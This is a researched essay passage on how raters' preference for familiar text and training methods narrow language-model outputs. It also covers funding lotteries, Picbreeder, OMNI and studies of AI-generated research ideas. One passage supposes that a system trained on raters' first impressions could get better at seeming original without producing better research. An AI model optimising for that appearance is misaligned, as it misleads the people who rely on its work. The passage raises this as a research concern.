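Carson and colleagues say the ideal test would randomly assign grant applications to different ways of combining scores and then follow the results for many years. They think this is probably politically infeasible at the NIH, but they report that Franzoni and Stephan were running a related experiment on funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which already has records of how its panels treated novel proposals.

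A smaller funder can run two methods side by side. According to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, the foundation had applicants review one another's proposals in 2024 while a traditional panel judged the same round, and it committed to funding the choices of both. A funder could compare a lottery or a golden ticket with an ordinary panel in the same way, provided someone also measured each proposal's novelty before the results came in.

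Existing lotteries provide part of a randomised trial, because chance alone decides which proposals in the pool are funded. Comparing the later work of winners and losers can show what a grant achieves, but not whether the screening was biased, because the proposals that failed screening never entered the draw.

To find that out, a funder would have to fund a few randomly chosen proposals that its reviewers had rejected, excluding any that were unsafe or unethical. If New Zealand had funded one in twenty of its 308 rejected applications, it would have spent NZ$2.3 million on about 15 extra projects over seven years. Fifteen projects would be enough to detect only a large mistake, so several funders would need to pool their results. They would also have to explain to the public why they were paying for research that their own experts had rejected.

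## How does raters' preference for the familiar enter an AI system's training?

Training turns raters' choices into general tendencies in a language model, which then writes millions of answers that no rater sees. If raters slightly prefer familiar wording, training can produce a model that uses little else. Developers therefore can't set aside raters' judgments as easily as a funder that distrusts its reviewers, which can choose proposals by lottery or overrule the reviewers on a single proposal.

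### A bonus for typical wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe this typicality bias with a simple formula. They assume that the reward for an answer *y*, as inferred from raters' choices, has two parts:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first part is the answer's true quality. The second depends on the probability that a reference model assigns to the answer. This model is a base model, trained only to predict text, so it assigns a high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. The weight *α* is the strength of the bias. If *α* is zero, raters care only about quality, and if it is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

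"Typical" here means typical of the base model's training text, which is much broader than any rater's reading. The model may assign a high probability to a stock phrase from contract law that a rater finds strange. The formula therefore measures familiarity bias accurately only when the text that is probable under the model is roughly the text that raters find familiar, as is probably the case for everyday English.

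### From a slight preference to a strong one

The last stage of training looks for the probabilities *π*(*y*) that give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A number *β* sets the size of the penalty. At the best solution, training can't gain anything by shifting probability from one answer to another, which means that

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

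is the same for every answer. Rearranging this shows that *π*(*y*) is proportional to the reference probability times *e* to the power *r*(*y*)/*β*. If we now put in the biased reward, its second part becomes another power of the reference probability:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels out. Among these answers, training raises each one's original probability to the power 1 + *α*/*β* and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

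Suppose that a base model gives two equally good answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1, so the power is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is about 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ is about 0.0041, the trained model gives the first answer 92 per cent of the time and the second 8 per cent. Halving the penalty *β* to 0.05 makes the split 99 to 1. Researchers call this kind of narrowing mode collapse, because the model concentrates on the most probable answer, or mode. With unbiased raters, the power would be 1 and the split would stay at 60 to 40.

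### How strong is the bias?

To estimate *α*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5), each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

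An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win with raters about 59 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* greatly overstates this effect when it reports that raters "almost always" picked the answers that base models ranked as most likely.

One of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or more complete, and a base model may also assign it a higher probability. *When are likely answers right?* finds that more probable answers are often more correct, depending on the task and the model, so answers with the same correctness rating may still differ a little in accuracy. Some of the estimated *α* could therefore reflect good judgement by the raters.

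Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This shows the pattern is common, but the comparison did not control for answer quality, and in one dataset GPT-4, not people, supplied the preferences.

The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* from the average log-probability per token. In an answer of 100 tokens, a difference of 1 in the total is a difference of only 0.01 in the average, so an *α* of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to 0.0057 for the total.

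| Value of *α* for the whole answer | *β* | Power | Split after training, starting from 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the earlier example) | 0.1 | 6 | 92–8 |
| 0.0057 (the estimate, for 100 tokens) | 0.1 | 1.06 | 61–39 |
| 0.0057 (the estimate, for 100 tokens) | 0.01 | 1.57 | 65–35 |

The 92–8 split illustrates the mechanism, but the HelpSteer estimate does not imply a split that extreme for answers of ordinary length. However, two long answers can differ in probability by far more than 60 to 40, and then even a power close to 1 can change the odds considerably. The data are stronger evidence that raters are biased toward typical text than that this bias causes most of the narrowing.

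### Beyond the range of the data

The HelpSteer answers were ordinary replies to ordinary requests, and the formula fits a straight line to them. It subtracts the same amount from the reward for every tenfold drop in an answer's probability, however improbable the answer already is. If *α* is 0.5 for the whole answer, raters would split evenly between a typical answer and one 100 times less probable only if unbiased raters would choose the less probable one 91 per cent of the time. For an answer a million times less probable, unbiased raters would have to choose it 99.9 per cent of the time.

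A straight-line trend between novelty and ratings can't be reliably extended to very unusual answers. The medical school's evaluators preferred moderate novelty, so their scores did not follow a straight line. Raters of AI outputs might likewise like a slightly unusual answer and reject a very unusual one, or they might stop noticing differences once both answers are strange.

Extending the line with more data would also be hard. Because most extremely improbable text is nonsense, researchers would need pairs in which a very unusual answer is known to be as good as a typical one. HelpSteer's correctness ratings could be used to find such pairs for ordinary questions, where raters could check the answers, but raters cannot check a new research programme that way.

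### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no new training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A model asked for a single joke usually gives the most typical one, but when it is asked for several with probabilities, the variety of its jokes should resemble the variety in the text the base model learned from.

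For example, they asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". The three direct answers they print all begin with a woman named Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend who had moved to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, according to a measure of how much their meanings differed. In a separate study, people rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

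| | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less benefit from the probabilities in a comparison of Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, also asking for probabilities reduced the share of answers it covered from 93 to 87 per cent with one placement of the instructions, and raised it from 76 to 78 per cent with another.

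The method also works better on larger models, which gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. This may help explain why the small model Zephyr wrote stories that were no less predictable when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked it for improbable ones.

More diverse outputs are useful to someone looking for ideas, but other people may have already written about those ideas. Many people have written about the end of the universe, for example. Verbalized Sampling is designed to recover the variety of the base model, so an idea that was very improbable before preference training will usually remain improbable.

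Developers can also change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that retain rare, high-quality answers or that reward novelty and surprise along with usefulness. These methods still need a measure of quality. If a reward model with a typicality bias provides that measure, the methods may discard good unusual answers before their rarity can count in their favour.

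### Would training narrow the outputs anyway?

Xiao and colleagues blame the training method rather than the raters. They argue that the method distorts preferences even if the reward model represents them perfectly, because dividing the reward by a small *β* enlarges every difference. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer apples to oranges, and a model starts out recommending the two equally often. With *β* at 1, training would reproduce the 70–30 split. With *β* at 0.5, the split would be 84 to 16, and with *β* at 0.1, the model would almost never recommend oranges.

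A *β* of 1 is not a general solution, because the result also depends on the reference model's starting probabilities. If the model had started by recommending apples 60 per cent of the time, training would raise that to 78 per cent.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. A model that fully optimises this new objective gives answers in the same proportions as people prefer them, which they call preference matching. In tests on two small language models, a measure of the mismatch between the model and the reward model was 29 and 41 per cent lower than with standard training.

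Preference matching corrects the method but leaves the raters' bias in place. The table applies both kinds of training to the earlier example of two equally good answers that start at 60 and 40 per cent:

| | Unbiased raters | Raters with *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, *β* = 0.1 | 60–40 | 92–8 |
| Preference matching | 50–50 | 55–45 |

The two explanations are therefore compatible. Here the bias alone produces a split of 55 to 45, and standard training makes it much larger. Standard training enlarges any small difference in reward between equally good answers, including one caused by random error in the reward model, and does not narrow the choice between them if their rewards are exactly equal.

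Other researchers find causes that involve no raters. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that training with a penalty can favour a narrow range of answers even when a program checks them and gives every correct one the same reward. If the starting model uses one correct solution 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, equal rewards preserve that imbalance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, not to the penalty, which only counteracts it.

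### Separating the raters from the method

Researchers could test directly whether typicality bias is the main cause of the narrowing by training copies of the same model in the four ways shown in the table. To simulate unbiased raters, they could select pairs of equally good answers so that the more typical one won half the time. If the outputs narrowed as much with these pairs as with the original ones, typicality bias would not be the main cause. Researchers could also check which answers became dominant. Random errors in the reward would sometimes make an unusual answer dominant, whereas typicality bias would consistently favour the answers that were already most probable under the base model.

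In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this narrowing at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of language models with public training data. The models learned first from example answers, then from preferred and rejected answers, and finally from automatic rewards, except for the "RL-Zero" models, which skipped the first two stages. "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models answer directly. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

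| Model | Change from example answers | Change from preference pairs | Change from automatic rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In each of the first two models, most of the loss of diversity came before training on preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they asked the Tulu models for poems directly. Diversity fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after training on example answers, and then to 10.8 per cent after preference training. Raters' choices in preference training cannot have caused the earlier loss.

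Raters may still have influenced the first stage indirectly, because the Think models learned from answers by two other language models, whose own training may have included human preferences. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that using only two models as sources caused much of the loss of diversity, since the Instruct models learned from more varied sources and kept more diversity at that stage.

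Preference pairs clearly reduced diversity in the Instruct models, but this is weak evidence about human raters because a GPT model judged some of the pairs. On a set of school mathematics problems, automatic rewards alone removed 37 percentage points of the base model's diversity in the Instruct version. Training can evidently narrow outputs even when it doesn't use anyone's preferences.

RL-Zero's stories were as varied as the base model's, but a model judge chose them over the base model's only about half the time. The same judge chose the stories of the fully trained Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero therefore does not show that developers could avoid narrowing without giving up gains in quality. Some narrowing also consists of removing mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss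 of diversity remained for a set of programming exercises, compared with 83 per cent for a test of following instructions.

Training does not always make outputs too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' outputs can also be more diverse than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset. On this evidence, typicality bias probably contributes to the narrowing but explains only part of it. Even a partial effect could matter for unprecedented work, because the bias always works against the least typical answers.

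### How far can one rater be trusted?

The model of typicality bias assumes that raters can recognise quality and add a bonus for familiar text. But raters often disagree too much for a single rating to be good evidence of quality. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of AI answers from 1 to 100. The answers came from 100 everyday conversations with chatbots. Some participants read the answers, and the others heard them in a synthetic voice.

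| | One rater | Average of about nine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, text | .24 | .74 |
| Reliability, audio | .31 | .81 |

When people read the answers, only about a quarter of the variation in a single rater's scores reflected agreement among raters about how the answers differed. By the Spearman-Brown formula, scores would have to be averaged across about 29 raters to reach a reliability of .90.

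Broukhim and colleagues also found that, by average rating, readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as chance would predict. The two groups may have valued different things, since listeners' comments focused more on the user. But many of the pairs were close, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner. Average ratings can also reliably separate good answers from bad ones across all the prompts but be unreliable for ranking two similar answers to the same prompt, and a reward model has to learn that ranking.

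Both groups of raters gave higher ratings to longer answers and to whichever answer came second, tendencies that had little to do with quality. Researchers can cancel out the effect of order by varying it, as Broukhim and colleagues did. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may be more helpful. Length might also affect the estimate of typicality bias if longer answers have a higher average probability per token.

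### Ratings without an opinion

Some raters may have no real preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in *Position* to argue that preference feedback often has this problem. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random when researchers asked again later. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant.

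Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such answers from preferences that people construct on the spot. A constructed preference reflects something the person cares about, but a different wording or order might have brought another consideration to mind. They expect constructed preferences to be common when people judge unfamiliar situations, but think raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

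They examined two datasets of ratings of AI outputs and prompts to see how much inconsistent raters matter. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is biased in one direction. But both changes could occur without such a bias, because removing any raters will reverse some close majorities, and people who answer at random will pull an average toward the middle of the scale without favouring either side. The study also concerned harm, so it does not show how often people rate original work without having an opinion about it.

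Suppose that 100 raters compare an unusual answer with a conventional one, but only 40 understand both well enough to have an opinion, and 32 of those prefer the unusual answer. If the other 60 choose at random, about 30 of them will pick the unusual answer, and its overall share will be about 62 per cent, compared with 80 per cent among the raters who understood both. If 42 of the 60 choose the conventional answer because it looks safer, the share will be exactly 50 per cent. The reward model will then score the two answers equally, and standard training will preserve whatever advantage the conventional one had in the base model.

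Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether raters give the same answer when they see a question again, when its wording changes or when the options appear in a different order. Developers could then give less weight to inconsistent ratings. This would help if the 60 raters in the example were guessing, but not if they always chose whatever looked more conventional, because their answers would then be consistent. To detect that preference, a developer would need some pairs of answers in which people who understand both have already judged the unusual one to be at least as good.

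## How far can human feedback guide a system that produces unprecedented work?

Human choices can guide a system without narrowing what it produces. On Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, people gave simple feedback by picking the images they liked, and they ended up with a large and varied collection of pictures that nobody had planned.

### Breeding pictures without a goal

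A Picbreeder user saw 15 images, each drawn by a small neural network, and picked one or more as parents. The site then randomly changed and combined the parents' networks to make the next 15. After about 20 rounds, the user might publish a favourite, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. Users published over 10,000 images, according to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017). Most images such networks can draw are meaningless blobs, as *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) points out, but users found skulls, butterflies and cars among them.

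The ancestors of these images often looked nothing like them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding from a picture that resembled an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like a car's wheels. Someone who wanted a car would have had no reason to start from that face. The surprise gave Stanley the idea for novelty search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that when researchers later made the skull and the butterfly explicit goals for the same algorithm, it could not find them again.

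Picbreeder's users only had to find an image interesting, not predict what it would lead to. If one user lost interest in a published image, another could take it up years later. But users could judge a picture at a glance, which nobody can do with a research programme. They also passed over more than 200 images for each one they published, and nobody knows what the rejected images could have become.

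*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with a model that can interpret images. The table compares the resulting collections with the one made by human users. The first measure is how closely the best images matched 1,824 everyday things, and the other two are how much the images and their captions varied. Higher is better for all three.

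| Who chose the images | Match to everyday things | Variety of images | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| A model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The same model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On its own, the model found recognisable things, but its collections were hardly more varied than random ones because it published dozens of versions of the same few shapes. Giving it a different personality in each session made the collections much more varied. But 10 to 20 per cent of the images were then noisy patterns, so the captions may have scored highly partly because software described noise in many different ways.

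Earle and colleagues think people took bolder steps than the model. In their example, people reached a car by way of a face, an eye and a frog, while the model reached one through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. That is only one pair of examples, and the researchers did not ask anyone else to judge the collections.

### A stand-in for human interest

People cannot judge every choice when a system makes millions of them. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) therefore used a language model to predict what people would find interesting. They trained a program to play Crafter, a simple version of the video game Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible ones.

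An existing method favours tasks on which the program's success rate is changing. This avoids the impossible tasks but not the boring ones. OMNI adds a filter, which uses the language model to pick out the interesting tasks and multiplies the sampling weight of the others by 0.001. If all 105 feasible tasks started with the same weight, the interesting ones would get 14 per cent of the practice without the filter and over 99 per cent with it. In a typical run, the program learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with the filter, 9 without it, and 3 when it practised tasks at random.

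But Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were easy to recognise as repeats, so the experiment does not show that a language model can recognise when something nobody has written about is interesting. If the model wrongly labelled one of the 15 tasks boring, that task's share of the practice would fall from 6.6 per cent to 0.007 per cent, and the program would probably never learn it. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model compare each new task with the most similar earlier ones. This should catch more repeats, but it still relies on the model's judgement of what is interesting.

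### When people can no longer follow

By Hughes and colleagues' definition, an open-ended system must remain learnable, but an observer may eventually stop learning from it. The system is then no longer open-ended for that observer, even if its work is as good as ever. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, also learned by playing against itself. An average Go player stops learning from it sooner than a professional does, because the average player cannot work out how to copy its unusual style.

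Someone who has reached that point cannot easily tell a brilliant artifact from static, because both are unpredictable and neither becomes clearer with more examples. Developers could try to compensate by asking more people. The table shows how many raters they would need for the majority to pick the better of two outputs 95 per cent of the time, assuming the raters make mistakes independently.

| Chance that one rater picks the better output | Raters needed |
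|---|---|
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 51% | about 6,800 |
| Below 50% | no number is enough |

The last row describes raters who judge work by its familiarity when they do not understand it. Adding more of these raters only makes the wrong verdict more certain, as in the earlier grant example.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that people could not give such a system informed guidance, and that developers should build systems that explain their discoveries or teach people about them. They also want systems to point out unexpected results that might be important, because a system without guidance might pursue obscure theorems or useless proteins. These are proposals for research, and the proposal to point out important results is circular unless the system has some way to tell which ones matter.

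### Work that can prove itself

In some fields, people can find out whether a work is good without understanding it first. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol came as a complete surprise to him and the commentators (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*), and AlphaGo won the game.

Winning a game is weak evidence that a particular move was good, because a player can win despite a mistake. Even a long record of wins can hide a weakness. Hughes and colleagues mention that researchers found strategies that beat versions of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. But players can test a doubtful move again in other games, and every game produces a clear result.

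People may also come to understand such moves. Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero that did not appear in human games. They kept only the ideas another program could learn and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the edge of the board with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four found its moves more often.

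This suggests that experts' understanding can grow along with a system's abilities. But the researchers tested only four people and compared them with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They also excluded ideas that the other program could not learn, which made success more likely. The study therefore cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

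Mathematics has a check too, but it covers less. A proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and a proof that passes is correct however strange it looks, provided the formal statement means what its author intended. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs an expert reader, who may lose patience with an unfamiliar argument or miss an error in it.

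| Work | What a check can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A way of playing Go | Whether it wins | Why it works |
| A formal proof | Whether it is correct | Whether the theorem matters |
| A computer program | How well it does on a test | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| A poem or picture | Nothing about its artistic value | All of its artistic value |

Art has no equivalent of winning a game. Later opinion is the closest thing to a check on early judgments, but it may improve simply because people get used to the work, as perhaps happened with the look of the Aeron chair.

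### Ideas that looked better than they were

Raters can also be too generous to new ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 language technology experts reviewed research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. Their average novelty score was 5.64 out of 10 for the model's ideas and 4.84 for the human ideas, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

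In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers were randomly assigned ideas on topics they knew and spent an average of 103 hours on each. A new group of experts reviewed the resulting short papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
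|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up scoring slightly lower, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The first and later scores were only weakly related on most measures, so the first reviews were a poor guide to how a project would turn out.

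The reviewers clearly did not mark the AI ideas down for seeming new, but it is less clear that they overrated the ideas' novelty. Disappointing results may have lowered the second novelty score, even though whether an idea works does not affect whether it is new. Similarly, a risky plan led grant reviewers to mark down an investigator whose description had not changed. The score may also have fallen because a paper gives reviewers more detail to compare with earlier work. The drop in effectiveness, from 6.00 to 4.13, is easier to interpret because the second reviewers could see the experimental results.

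If developers had trained a reward model on the first set of scores, it would have learned to favour the ideas whose scores later fell the most. A system that learns from people's first impressions could get better at seeming original without producing better research.

### Running the idea instead of rating it

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, avoided asking anyone whether an idea was good. They had language models propose methods for 12 scientific computing tasks, such as detecting anomalies in data, and then write programs that the researchers could run and score. They defined the creativity of a proposal as

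$$\text{creativity} = (1-p)\times u\times(1-v)$$

Here *p* reflects how often the model proposes the same idea, *u* is how much the program improves on a baseline, and *v* is how strongly existing knowledge suggests it will work. The first factor measures novelty relative to the model's own proposals, not to all earlier research. On the researchers' scale, an idea that appears once in 112 proposals gets the maximum of 1 for originality, and one that appears ten times gets 0.51. If both ideas achieve half the best known improvement and have a *v* of 0.4, their creativity scores are 0.30 and 0.15.

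Models produced more original ideas when the researchers withheld most of the task description. Average originality rose from 0.926 to 0.955 and non-obviousness from 0.609 to 0.713. The usefulness of the best 1 per cent of proposals rose from 0.524 to 0.571, but this could be chance, as each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. Obvious ideas worked nearly as well as surprising ones on these tasks, as another prompt gave a similar usefulness of 0.530 with a non-obviousness of only 0.104.

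To save computing time, Xu and colleagues also trained a model on the results of 40,733 earlier proposals so that it could discard weak new ones before they were run. When it discarded half of a new set, it kept 82 per cent of the proposals in the top 5 per cent for usefulness, whereas random choice would have kept about 50 per cent. Language models prompted to judge the proposals did worse, even when given the results of four similar ones.

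Unlike a funding panel, Xu and colleagues had results for both good and bad proposals. But they tested the model on the same 12 tasks it had learned from, so it may be much less useful for a new kind of problem.

A language model also judged how obvious the proposals were, and five researchers with doctoral-level training checked its judgements. Their ratings correlated with the model's at .56. The researchers saw only proposals that had already beaten the best existing method, so a dislike of strange ideas could not have eliminated a good one. This division of work requires an easy and trustworthy test of value, and no such test exists for a poem or a theory of history.

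### Users who wanted surprises

The raters who train a language model usually judge answers to ordinary requests and may not want originality, though some people do. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that their human owners configure and steer. The agents' posts became less varied over the weeks, but those of a minority stayed unusually varied. The researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53.

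Among owners whose agents were more varied than the median, 68.6 per cent named originality as one of the three main qualities they used to judge their agent's development, compared with 38.9 per cent of other owners. This evidence is thin because the *p*-value was .046 and, with nine qualities to choose from, one difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Some owners may also have come to value originality because their agents happened to be interesting. The study also measured only how much the posts differed, not their quality.

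The interviews are more helpful about what these owners did. One gave his agent books and long conversations on many topics instead of a narrow task. Another noticed that his agent kept responding to the same things, so he widened its subject from food prices to finance. Both guided their agents by influencing what they had to work with, rather than by choosing between two finished answers. This kind of guidance could help when a person cannot yet judge the output but can tell that it has become repetitive.

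### Changing how people give feedback

Developers who still need ratings could let people abstain when they do not understand an output. In the earlier example where only 40 of 100 raters understood both answers, the unusual answer would keep its 80 per cent share instead of falling to 62 or 50. None of the studies above tested abstention. It would leave the fewest ratings for the most original outputs, and a developer who dropped every pair with many abstentions would remove those outputs from the training data. People can also be wrong about whether they understand something.

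Judging again later has better support, because the second reviews in Si and colleagues' study differed so much from the first. But those reviewers had results to look at, and asking people to rate the same untested idea twice might only measure how used to it they have become. Results are also expensive: the 43 projects took almost 4,400 hours and cost roughly $114,000 in pay for the people who carried them out, not counting computing and reviewing. A developer could afford this only for a small sample of outputs, but that might still show whether raters' first impressions are too harsh or too generous.

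A developer could also explain a work to raters before they judge it. The grandmasters' progress shows that some explanations can work, but those players were learning moves from a program already proven to be strong. In a field without such proof, a good explanation could make a bad idea more convincing. The studies above did not test explanations in such fields. A fair trial would give raters equally polished explanations of good and bad ideas whose results were already known, and measure whether their ratings became more accurate or merely higher.

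The last option is to keep outputs that divide raters, as some funders might do with disputed proposals. Picbreeder came close to this, since an image needed only one person's interest to survive. This works when storing an output costs almost nothing and someone may return to it. In the version with 1,000 artificial personalities, however, varied tastes also preserved a lot of noise. No study here compared a system that keeps disputed outputs with one that follows the average rating. Such a comparison would need to measure how many disputed outputs later led to something valuable and how much time people spent looking through the rest.
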